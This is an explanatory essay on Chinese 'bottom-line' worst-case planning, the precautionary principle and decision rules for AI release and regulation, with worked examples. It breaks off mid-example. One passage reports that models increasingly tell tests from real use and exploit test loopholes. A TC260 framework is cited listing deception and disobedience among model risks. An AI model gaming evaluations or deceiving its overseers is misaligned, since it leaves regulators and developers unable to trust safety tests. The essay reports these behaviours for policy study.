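# Bottom-line thinking and precautionary planning in AI governance

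## What bottom-line thinking means and where it comes from

Bottom-line thinking (底线思维, *dixian siwei*) is a habit of planning in Chinese politics in which officials start from the worst outcome they must prevent and work back to what has to be in place beforehand. Chinese leaders apply it to typhoons, the property market and, since at least 2019, artificial intelligence. The most similar Western idea is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against serious harm. AI governance is the laws, company policies and institutions through which people try to keep AI systems safe. Both ideas are relevant to it because many of the AI harms that worry governments have not happened yet and nobody can estimate them well.

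The translation "bottom line" is misleading because in English the phrase means the last figure in an account, and so the thing that matters in the end. The Chinese 底线 means a minimum level that somebody has to defend. XISU's *百个双语词汇98底线思维* (2021), an entry in a bilingual glossary from a foreign-languages university in Xi'an, avoids this confusion by translating the whole phrase as "Preparing for Worst-Case Scenarios". The Chinese entry describes a thinker who calculates risks carefully, estimates the worst that could happen and comes to terms with it. It also gives the second half of the official formula, which is to prepare for the bad while striving for the best result. The doctrine therefore allows people to push ahead once they have secured the minimum.

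Officials often pair the phrase with an older one, 未雨绸缪, literally "bind up before the rain". It comes from a poem in the ancient *Book of Songs* about a bird that binds up its nest before the weather turns, and translators usually render it as "preparing for a rainy day" or "take precautions". Bottom-line thinking is about what to plan against, and the older phrase adds when to plan. Xinhua, the state news agency, says in *坚持人民至上 筑牢底线思维* (2026) that holding to bottom-line thinking requires 未雨绸缪.

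Kong's *论毛泽东对底线思维的探索与思考* traces bottom-line thinking to Mao Zedong, who wanted policy to be based on the worst possibility even while he professed confidence in the outcome. When the Politburo, the Party's leading committee, met to study natural disasters in April 2026, Xi Jinping asked for both bottom-line thinking and the harsher "extreme-case thinking" (极限思维), People's Daily (2026) reported.

### The speech of January 2019

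Xi has urged the method on officials since he became Party leader in 2012, and on 21 January 2019 he opened a seminar devoted to it at the Central Party School in Beijing. Provincial and ministerial leaders attended, as did the rest of the Politburo's Standing Committee. The public record is a summary by Xinhua, *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*. Xi covered major risks in seven fields: politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the Party itself. He told his audience to watch for "black swans", shocks that nobody foresees, and "gray rhinos", obvious dangers that people ignore.

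Both Chinese phrases appear in the summary. Xi named bottom-line thinking as one of six ways of thinking that officials should master, and he used 未雨绸缪 twice, once about economic risks and once about risk in general. In a passage on the security of science and technology, he called for faster work on an early-warning and monitoring system, and on legislation for six technologies: AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots. This was almost four years before ChatGPT was released.

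For a working unit the useful part comes near the end, where Xi asked for four mechanisms. The summary only names them. Chen Yixin, then secretary-general of the Party commission that oversees the police and the courts, spelled them out in an essay of June 2019, which Melanie Hart and Jordan Link translated in Center for American Progress' *Chinese President Xi Jinping's Philosophy on Risk Management*:

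- Risk assessment means regular sweeps for risk factors and early signs in one's own area, with countermeasures aimed at what turns up.
- Risk review of decisions means that nobody takes a major decision without first assessing its risks. Chen wanted this to be "an unavoidable part of the process".
- Coordination means that departments pass risk information to one another and act together.
- Assigned responsibility means that each level of government carries its own duties, so that no layer can push the blame onto the next.

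Most risk managers would recognise these four, but none of them specifies how likely or how bad a risk must be before somebody acts. Chinese officials do have a rule for that in typhoon defence.

### Typhoon defence in Zhejiang

Zhejiang is a coastal province south of Shanghai, and Xi was its Party secretary from 2002 to 2007. In August 2004 Typhoon Rananim struck it with winds of up to 45 metres per second. It was the largest typhoon to make landfall in China since 1956, according to an account carried by the Asian Disaster Reduction Center (ADRC). Xinhua links that storm to the province's present approach, known as the "four rather-thans" (四个宁可). Officials should take ten precautions, nine of them in vain, rather than fail once; hear people curse before the storm rather than weep after it; assume that the storm will come rather than that it won't; and assume that it will be severe rather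 than mild. Xi had already used a version of the first line when he worked in Fujian, the next province down the coast.

The first line gives a rough measure of how much false alarms matter, and it implies a break-even probability (the probability of harm above which a precaution is worth taking) of one in ten or lower. The second is about the official's own incentives. Whoever orders an evacuation will hear complaints and, under the rule, must put up with them. The last two settle doubt in favor of the worse case.

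Zhejiang applied the rule to Typhoon Bavi in July 2026. The storm formed on 2 July, and five days before landfall the province had its departments draw up plans in six stages. By 8 a.m. on 11 July, Zhejiang had moved nearly 1.72 million people, according to Xinhua's *Typhoon Bavi makes landfall in east China's Zhejiang* (2026), and at 11 a.m. it raised its emergency response to the highest level. By 7 p.m. it had moved more than 2.68 million people, 12,154 schools, kindergartens and similar institutions were closed, and 830 building sites were idle. Bavi made landfall at about 11:20 that night.

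Some people thought these precautions absurd. *台风来袭，浙江为什么要“小题大做”？* ("With a typhoon coming, why is Zhejiang making such a fuss over a small matter?", People's Daily Online, 2026) discussed internet users who questioned whether a storm that had not arrived could justify them. The province answered that human life outweighs everything.

Yang Shengjie, head of Zhejiang's emergency department, gave a fuller defence in an interview with Ji (2026), *浙江如何打赢防御台风“巴威”这场大仗硬仗*. For Typhoon Bavi, the province had set three bottom lines: no breach of a major dam or dyke, no widespread and lasting flooding of cities, and no incident with mass casualties. The evacuation rules told local teams to move people whenever they could not judge a danger accurately. Officials later counted 46 landslides and debris flows that had hit the homes of 74 evacuated households, and they credited the evacuations with keeping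 270 people safe. The province reported no deaths.

270 is about one ten-thousandth of the 2.68 million people evacuated. The comparison is unfair to the province because it leaves out anyone whom wind or flood would have killed, but it shows how far officials will go beyond nine in ten. The province also reported all these results itself. AP's *Typhoon Bavi makes landfall in eastern China* (2026) reported the landfall and an evacuation of more than a million people, which supports the scale of the evacuation but doesn't show how many lives it saved.

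The order to move people was the last step of a long preparation. Zhejiang had mapped about 126,000 risk points, divided its danger zones into 15,000 small units, trained the people in charge of them and drilled the residents. It opened 19,000 shelters with supplies for 72 hours. By the end of May, before the storm season, inspectors had fixed 12,535 hazards. Everyone could also watch the storm approach for nine days, but people planning for AI accidents can't count on that kind of warning.

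### The same words applied to AI

Chinese diplomats used this vocabulary at the United Nations before Xi applied it to AI internationally. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023), China's UN ambassador, told the Security Council that safety "is the bottom line that must be upheld". He asked for risk warning and response mechanisms, and for assurance that people can "press the stop button at critical moments". In *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, his successor, Fu (2024), called safety and control the "bottom-line requirement" for technology and said AI must stay under human control at all times. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that reckless competition between countries over AI would end in a "gray rhino", a term from the 2019 speech.

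In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, its first since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi said that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Chinese bodies have since begun to develop the emergency response system through plans and guidelines. Most of Xi's remarks, however, concerned chips, software, talent, finance and winning superiority in the field, with only one paragraph on risk.

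In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, six days after Bavi, Xi (2026) repeated the list from the study session and added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down an AI system. Xinhua's Chinese summary of the speech also uses the doctrine's own term, in the phrase 筑牢安全底线, "build up the safety bottom line". The term is lost in the English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), where China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs translates the phrase as "strengthen the line of security". Both summaries omit the sentence on loss of control, which appears in the full text.

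Specialists disagree about how much that sentence means. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. In January he had raised the danger for future technologies in general. Arcesati doubted that the sentence shows concern about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. "Controllable" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group saw a real but modest shift. She wrote that safety used to come at the bottom of leaders' remarks and has moved up as Chinese models approach the frontier, while the requirements on those models remain modest.

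China's more technical bodies are blunter about AI risk than its leaders. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a September 2026 framework from TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" of AI systems improving themselves and lists deception and disobedience among model risks. MIRI, an American research institute, gathered such statements to show that China would cooperate on AI, so its selection favors evidence for that view. Even so, the framework's wording is far more specific than anything in Xi's speeches.

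### Weng's design requirements

An engineer could not tell from any of these statements what to build. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Central Party School, where Xi gave the 2019 speech, has tried to provide that detail in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (Weng, 2025). His example of the outcome to prevent is the Chernobyl nuclear accident. He argues that ordinary risk control looks at how a danger develops and the harm it does. For AI, he would add an earlier stage, the peculiar nature of the system that causes the danger, and a later one, the effects that continue after the harm. His principles are therefore transparency, prevention and stopping harm from passing to later generations. His main design requirements fall under prevention.

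Weng's first concept is the safety threshold, the point in a system's development up to which people can still control its risks. He argues that a fixed threshold is either so cautious that it blocks useful work or out of date once conditions change. So he wants developers to recalibrate it continually based on the system's internal state, its surroundings and its record of past incidents. They would have to justify each change to outside reviewers and show users the current safety level.

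Weng's second requirement is to plan for the worst case, which he sees as AI escaping human control and bringing down values, science and social order together. He says designers should treat this as certain, not improbable. He therefore proposes physical cut-offs that work independently of the software, like a circuit breaker, and a graded list that matches capabilities to duties. A model that can write code by itself would be audited monthly. A robot's operator would post a bond in proportion to the most damage the robot could do. Developers would be liable for life.

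The third requirement is redundancy, by which he means safeguards that differ in kind, since copies of one safeguard tend to fail together. A city that runs its services on advanced AI should keep a basic offline version that can supply water and power. A developer should offer at least three technically different fallbacks for each point of risk, for a third party to test.

Weng reports no trial of any of these proposals. Some look buildable today, especially the offline fallback. Others require things nobody knows how to make, such as an ethics module that a system cannot bypass. The category of models that write code on their own now includes most leading systems, so it no longer separates dangerous models from ordinary ones. Treating the worst case as certain is the most awkward part, because although it guards against wishful thinking, it also removes any basis for deciding which of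 several worst cases should get funding.

### Political security and COVID-19

Bottom-line thinking is meant partly to protect the Party's own rule. In the 2019 speech, Xi told officials to "ensure China's political security" and went on to discuss public opinion, control of the internet and the political education of the young. Chen was more direct, writing that the most important task in preventing major risks is to protect the political security of the Party and the socialist system. The campaigns he listed include one against "color revolutions" and one against ideological risks online. A promise of "controllable" AI in a Chinese text may therefore refer to a model that follows the Party line as well as one that people can switch off.

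The other caution is that calling for bottom-line thinking does not ensure that officials practise it. Xi gave his speech in January 2019, and the new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan that December. Doctors there tried to warn colleagues late that month, and local police reprimanded them for spreading rumours. One of them, Li Wenliang, later died of the disease.

Hart and Link, writing for the Center for American Progress in February 2020, blamed the system Xi had built, which had concentrated decisions in Beijing. Wuhan's mayor said publicly that he had to "wait for authorization" before releasing information. Hart and Link also found the instructions on risk so vague that lower officials could hardly have known what to do. They expected Beijing to say that Xi had foreseen this kind of crisis and ordered everyone to prepare, but that local officials had not carried out his orders.

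On either account, preparations were missing where the first patients appeared, and the dispute is over whether the orders or the people who received them were at fault. The mayor had an obvious motive to blame higher officials. But the official account is hard to reconcile with the police reprimands, which show that doctors in Wuhan were punished for raising an alarm even though their warning was true. Under the typhoon rule, by contrast, an official who evacuates a village unnecessarily has still done the right thing. An AI company or ministry that adopts the language of bottom lines can ask which treatment its own engineers would expect if they raised an alarm.

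### Basic terms

The same few words come up wherever people try to put such a doctrine into practice, and they often use them loosely.

- Risk is the possibility of a harm whose likelihood and size someone can estimate.
- Uncertainty is the condition in which nobody has good grounds for putting a number on that likelihood.
- A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do.
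- A risk register is a maintained list of risks, each with an estimate of likelihood and harm, an owner, controls and a review date.
- A red line is an outcome, behaviour or use that a rule forbids whatever its benefits.
- A staged deployment rule allows the next step in training or release only when stated tests and safeguards are in place.
- A response plan is a document fixing in advance who detects, decides, stops, reports and repairs when an incident occurs.

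## Choosing a rule for acting under uncertainty

The typhoon rule suits officials who have seen many typhoons and know roughly how often one turns out badly. A developer deciding whether to release a new AI model has no such record, and neither does the ministry that supervises the developer. Both still have to decide, and two careful people can reach opposite conclusions about the same model because they follow different rules.

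The precautionary principle is the best-known family of such rules in law. It goes back to West German environmental policy in the mid-1970s. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein noted in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that versions of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ greatly in what they require.

### Three versions of the precautionary principle

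The mildest version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a government may not use lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The government can still decline to act because a measure costs too much or because it considers the damage minor. Principle 15 also leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants the measure, though their case need not be conclusive.

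In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a much stronger version. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). This version applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the harm is not serious or irreversible, and it does not require precautions to be cost-effective. Under it, people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established some cause-and-effect relationships, and the proponent of the activity bears the burden of proof.

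SEHN explained that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". No AI developer could literally do that, because nobody can test a general-purpose model in every use that people will find for it. As Sunstein points out, everything depends on what the party with the burden of proof has to show. If the rule required only that a model pass a list of specified tests, a developer could meet it.

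The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for officials. They first identify a possible dangerous effect, then obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, with the uncertainty identified at each stage. If the evaluation cannot determine the risk well enough, decision-makers judge whether society should accept the risk, which the Commission regards as a political question. They may do nothing, or they may fund research, warn the public or pass a binding measure.

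Any measure officials choose has to be proportional to the level of protection they want. The Commission says that they shouldn't aim for zero risk and should look for less restrictive measures that protect people equally well. A total ban can be excessive, though it is sometimes the only possible response. Officials must also treat similar cases alike, keep the measure consistent with earlier ones and examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. These include non-economic costs and benefits, and the Commission gives health more weight than money.

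A precaution also needs review. It stays in force while the data remain inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept, so it ends because of new evidence rather than on a fixed date. Someone has to keep looking for that evidence, so a ministry that restricted an AI model on these terms would need to make sure someone ran the tests that could justify lifting the restriction.

The European Commission decides case by case who bears the burden of proof. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives must show that a product is safe before they sell it. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary on EUR-Lex. A particular precautionary measure may shift the burden to the producer, but the Commission refused to make that a general rule.

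The Commission tells officials to compare the "most likely" consequences of acting and of not acting. This instruction suits AI badly because officials who follow it will overlook rare catastrophes. If a model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the most likely consequence of doing nothing is that no disaster happens. Elsewhere the Commission says that a missing probability does not justify inaction, and an annex allows officials to assume the worst case when data are poor. The annex also warns that combining such assumptions exaggerates the real risk, so officials who rely on them may expect catastrophe too often.

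### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak versions of the precautionary principle. He calls them a truism, useful against people who demand unambiguous evidence before they accept any regulation, and he considers most of the Commission's guidance sensible. He would match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak signs of harm might justify only research, while better evidence might justify a public warning, and still better evidence might justify controls.

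He criticizes the strong version, under which a government must regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He quotes a European conference on the seas, which declared that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about its safety is sufficient reason to stop it.

The strong version fails because regulation carries risks too. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses surgeons who give patients antibiotics to prevent infection. The drugs protect the patient but help resistant bacteria evolve, so a strong precautionary principle requires the surgeon both to give them and to withhold them. An AI ministry would face the same contradiction over a model that might help cure diseases but might also help someone cause one. Sunstein concludes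 that the strong principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

He thinks people fail to notice this because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they trust nature more than technology. They also focus on dangers that come easily to mind, pay little attention to probability and forget the side effects of regulation. Even a government that calls itself precautionary chooses which risks to take precautions against. For example, Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, but less cautious about mad cow disease.

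Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule about who must investigate. Shifting the burden of proof requires firms to research the risks of what they sell. Read this way, the principle need not paralyse anyone, because a regulator can approve a product once the firm has done the research. The regulator still has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a standard set too high would cause paralysis again.

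### Three ways of limiting the principle

One reply to Sunstein begins with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. Applied everywhere, the rule gives absurd results. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term danger. A regulator who followed maximin would have to reject the drug.

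The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), therefore kept maximin for a narrow set of cases. In Steel's summary, it applies when four conditions hold:

- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- The precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe.
- The precaution costs very little.
- Every alternative might end in catastrophe.

Steel objects that these conditions make the decision too easy. Several rules that usually disagree with maximin would recommend the same choice here, so the restricted case doesn't show which rule to follow when a precaution is expensive or unreliable. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, arguing from navigation practices that no single rule captures what careful people do.

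The four conditions are still a good test of arguments from the worst case. A ban on a class of models fails at least the condition on cost. Weng's proposed offline backup for a city's water and power comes closer to passing, because it could be fairly cheap and would work even if the AI system failed completely.

Sunstein offered no replacement for the precautionary principle in 2003, but his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) proposed one for catastrophes. When the worst case is catastrophic and regulators cannot assign it a reliable probability, his rule lets them take special measures to eliminate it. They must first consider what those measures cost and what new dangers they create. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics programme at the University of Texas, quotes his later description of the hardest cases and places AI among them. In these cases, a product has large benefits, the possible harm is catastrophic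 and nobody can specify its probability. Sunstein's rule permits extra caution in these cases but doesn't specify how much benefit people should give up for it.

Steel thinks the best reply is proportionality, the idea that a precaution should correspond to the risk. He first rejects a simpler repair, ignoring any threat below a set standard of evidence. The harms of the precaution may meet that standard too, and then the principle would again condemn the precaution it recommends. Lawyers usually state proportionality too vaguely to prevent this, so Steel divides it into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also condemn it. Efficiency means that people should prefer the consistent precaution with the least harmful side effects.

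Suppose a government wants to ban a model because it could plausibly cause mass deaths. Under the consistency requirement, officials must look for equally plausible ways the ban could cause mass deaths. If they find one, they need a different measure or a stricter standard of evidence for both sides. The requirement answers Sunstein's charge that people look at only some of the risks, and officials don't have to estimate a probability to apply it.

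The precautionary principle still presents some difficulty as a strict rule of choice. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves that two plausible versions of it are hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Most people accept some trade-offs of this kind, such as running a dangerous laboratory to make vaccines.

### Break-even probability

Another approach is to calculate a precaution's break-even probability. Let C be the cost of the precaution, which people pay whether or not the harm comes. Let L be the loss if the harm comes and nobody has prepared, and let e be the share of the loss that the precaution averts. If the probability of harm is p, the precaution saves p × e × L on average. It is worth taking when this is more than C. The break-even probability is therefore:

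p* = C/(eL)

The typhoon rule's threshold of one in ten follows from this formula. Ten precautions, nine of them in vain, cost 10C in total and avert a loss of eL once. If that is just acceptable, 10C equals eL, so p* is 10%.

Experts who disagree about the probability of a serious accident may still agree that it is above the break-even probability, p*. If one expert puts it at 2% and another at 30%, both should accept a precaution with a p* of 0.5%. Safeguards need testing because p* also depends on how well they work. A filter that stops 10% of the harm has a p* nine times that of an equally expensive filter that stops 90%.

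The 10% figure applies to evacuations and should not be used for AI without recalculating the costs. Weighing costs against expected losses also becomes a problem when the possible loss is very large. Phillips-Robins cites a minimum estimate of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. On that figure, a $6 billion precaution that removed the whole danger would be worth taking even if the probability of extinction were one in 100,000. With a high enough estimate, almost any story about extinction would justify almost any expense, a problem he calls fanaticism. His example is the suggestion that particle accelerators might create a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth, which could have stopped a whole branch of physics.

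His remedy is to distrust any calculation that depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. He also thinks officials should be able to defend the precaution in plain words, without the numbers. He adds that pandemics and some other dangers have "fat tails", meaning that extreme events are much more common than in the bell curve that describes people's heights. A few extreme events then dominate the average loss, and L is mostly a guess about things nobody has observed.

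### An invented release decision

Suppose a developer has a finished model that is either safe or dangerous. It can release the model fully, release it in stages to a few users at a time, or withhold it. Staged release gives up some of the benefit but limits the damage if the model is dangerous. The figures below are invented, and their units represent what the developer and the public gain or lose.

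| Option | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | +100 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Staged release | +80 | −500 | −500 | 500 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Expected value is the average result, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, full release is worth 100 − 10,100p, staged release 80 − 580p and withholding 0. The difference between staged and full release is 9,520p − 20, so they break even when p is 20/9,520, or about 0.21%, and staged release is better above that. The difference between withholding and staged release is 580p − 80, so withholding becomes better when p passes 80/580, or about 13.8%.

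A developer who follows maximin considers only the worst cases and withholds the model. Minimax regret is a less pessimistic rule. Regret is how far an option's outcome falls short of the best possible outcome in a given state, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the model is safe, withholding it means missing a gain of 100. If it is dangerous, staged release is 500 worse than withholding. The developer therefore withholds the model under this rule too.

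Neither rule uses p, the chance of danger, so both would lead the developer to withhold the model even if p were one in a million. Weng advises designers to treat the worst case as certain, which amounts to setting p at 100%. Expected value then also favors withholding.

Now suppose that if this developer withholds its model, a careless rival will release a similar one, so that withholding leads to a loss of 600 in the dangerous state. The worst case of withholding is now −600, against −500 for staged release, so the developer switches to staged release under maximin. It also switches under minimax regret, because the largest regret is 100 for withholding and 20 for staged release. Staged release is better than withholding whether the model is safe or dangerous, and expected value favors it at any p above 0.21%.

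If the rival's damage is between 400 and 500, the two worst-case rules conflict, with maximin favoring withholding and minimax regret favoring staged release. Steel points out that a principle cannot consist of both rules, since they can conflict.

The choice depends even more on what the rival does if the developer goes ahead. The argument for staged release rests on the assumption that going ahead would keep the rival's model off the market. If the rival releases anyway and its damage adds to the developer's, the outcome in the dangerous state is 600 worse under every option, and both rules favor withholding again. "If we don't, someone worse will" is therefore a weak argument until somebody shows that going ahead would keep the rival from releasing.

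The answer depends on which catastrophes people count. A developer who wants to release a system has a motive to imagine catastrophes caused by careless rivals, which a regulator who wants a ban has a motive to leave out. Reviewers should therefore ask for the worst outcome of each option, including doing nothing, and for the evidence behind it.

Bottom-line thinking, as Chinese officials describe it, differs from all three of these rules. It means securing a minimum and then striving for the best result. In the original case without a rival, the developer would name a loss that must not happen, discard every option that could cause it and pick the most valuable one left. If the limit is a loss of 1,000, the developer would choose staged release. If it is 100, only withholding remains. Once the careless rival appears, no option stays within a limit of 100, so the developer has to accept a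 lower minimum or find a new option, such as an agreement with the rival.

### The dispute over AI

In a Gulf Times article, Maciej Kuziemski, a policy fellow at the European University Institute, argued for applying the precautionary principle to AI. Forecasts of AI's effects ranged from small disruptions in the job market to human extinction, and estimates of how many jobs automation would destroy ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. He thought governments could not wait for science to settle such questions. The principle would let them shift the burden to the creators of algorithms, who would have to explain how their systems reach decisions. He also hoped it would give weaker voices more influence in a debate that companies dominate. His article doesn't address the harm that precautions could do.

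The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, took the opposite view in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). It traces the EU's AI Act to the precautionary principle because the Act sorts applications by expected risk and requires high-risk ones to pass tests before they reach the market. AEI argues that lawmakers designed this approach for older "big data" systems and that it does not suit generative models such as ChatGPT. It would rather regulate specific applications case by case. That would not cover harm a model could do during its developer's own tests, before anyone has built an application on it.

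In early 2025, Ethics Unwrapped doubted that the precautionary principle helps much with AI. Most versions of the principle apply only above a threshold of scientific knowledge, and experts disagree so widely about AI that it is unclear whether the evidence meets it. Even if it does, nobody can tell whether society would lose more from AI's harms or from giving up its benefits. Ethics Unwrapped still concluded that "better safe than sorry" is decent advice when experts speak of an apocalypse.

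Phillips-Robins gives the most careful rejection of maximin, in a work on how American agencies should handle catastrophic risks, including AI. He repeats Sunstein's objection that AI might cure the worst diseases or destroy humanity, and adds the practical objection that officials can't use maximin to choose a policy in a pandemic, because no policy eliminates the worst case. He argues that limiting the principle to threats above some level of plausibility doesn't help, because setting that level requires probabilities, and an official who has probabilities can weigh costs and benefits directly.

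Defenders of the principle reply that no probabilities exist for some dangers. Phillips-Robins answers with the economist Milton Friedman's argument that people act as if they assigned a probability to every event. Someone who takes the subway is treating the chance of a terrorist attack as negligible, whatever they say about it. An official choosing an AI policy makes a similar implicit estimate, even if the policy is to do nothing. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to estimate the costs and benefits openly and add a written justification.

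People can give worst cases special weight without claiming that the probabilities are unknown. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases the precautionary principle on risk-avoidance, which means giving bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would suggest. In the invented case without a rival, a developer who uses plain expected value would stop favoring staged release when the probability of danger reached about 13.8%. A developer who counts the dangerous state at twice its probability would stop at about 6.9%, but would still release a model with a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous.

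Friedman's argument also proves less than Phillips-Robins needs. If the developer in the invented case chooses staged release, an observer can infer only that it acts as if p were between 0.21% and 13.8%. The developer may not have a more exact figure. It needs enough evidence to place the danger inside that range, which is much easier than estimating the danger itself.

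## Deciding how early to act

The developer in the invented release decision had to choose at once, but real developers and governments can usually wait for better evidence. Waiting makes sense if they will learn something in the meantime and can still act on it afterwards, though neither is certain with AI.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves society exposed to risks. AI systems improve quickly, and researchers need time to study their effects on people. The report makes no policy recommendations.

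In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with controlling any new technology, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can change the technology easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they see the effects, the technology is entrenched, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, schools that build their teaching around chatbots may be unable to give them up even if the chatbots turn out to harm learning.

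With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, entrenchment can happen in a day, because the developer cannot recall them after release.

The evidence may not improve with time alone. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release. A government that wants to wait for better evidence therefore has to make sure someone is producing it.

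Several developers have already acted on weak evidence. In 2025 they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with extra safeguards. They acted because safety had not been proven, which is closer to the strong version of the precautionary principle in the Wingspread Statement than to the mild version in the Rio Declaration.

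### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Models do well on written virology tests, but until recently nobody knew how much they would help a beginner in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people around Boston who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet.

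The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). In the cell-growing task alone, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

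The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Opponents of new rules can quote the main result, while supporters can point out that AI might have more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

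The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results came out in February 2026, developers had also surpassed the models it tested. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tracks the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two weeks before the trial ended. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts it at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the month the results appeared. Software tasks are a poor guide to laboratory work, so these figures do not show that the newer model would have helped the novices more. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October.

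### What waiting is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed the value of waiting before making a decision that nobody can undo. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a piece of land that a government can develop or preserve. If the government preserves the land now, it can still develop it later, when it knows more, but developing it now removes that choice.

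Let D and P be the future benefits of development and preservation, which are uncertain today, and let E stand for an average over the possibilities. The value of being able to choose later is:

E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

Economists use the term option value, or quasi-option value, for the average result if a government learns the truth and then picks the better option, minus the result if it picks now using averages. This difference is never negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns. It exists even for people who do not mind risk.

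*Décision séquentielle et Principe de Précaution* (Treich, 2000) gives an example of a project, such as a dam or a new technology, that costs 500 and brings in 200 immediately. Its later benefits are worth either 1,000 or nothing, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 10%, starting now is worth about 155 on average, so the project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting one period gives up the 200 but is worth more, about 227 on average, because the government can then build only if the later benefits turn out to be real.

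In these cases the irreversible step is the project, so waiting is the cautious choice. A precaution can also be irreversible. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that policy costs may be impossible to recover, for example when people have bought equipment that has only one use. An AI law can create an agency and a compliance industry, and companies that have paid to meet the rules may not want to lose that advantage. Option value can therefore be a reason to delay regulating AI as well as a reason to delay releasing it.

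#### A worked example

Suppose a government can remove a possible danger now at a cost of 10. The danger is real with probability 20%, and if it is real and nobody stops it, the loss is 100. The break-even probability is 10%, so acting now is better than never acting. But the government can also wait a year and learn whether the danger is real. If it is, late action will still work with probability q, again at a cost of 10. If it is too late to act, the loss is 100.

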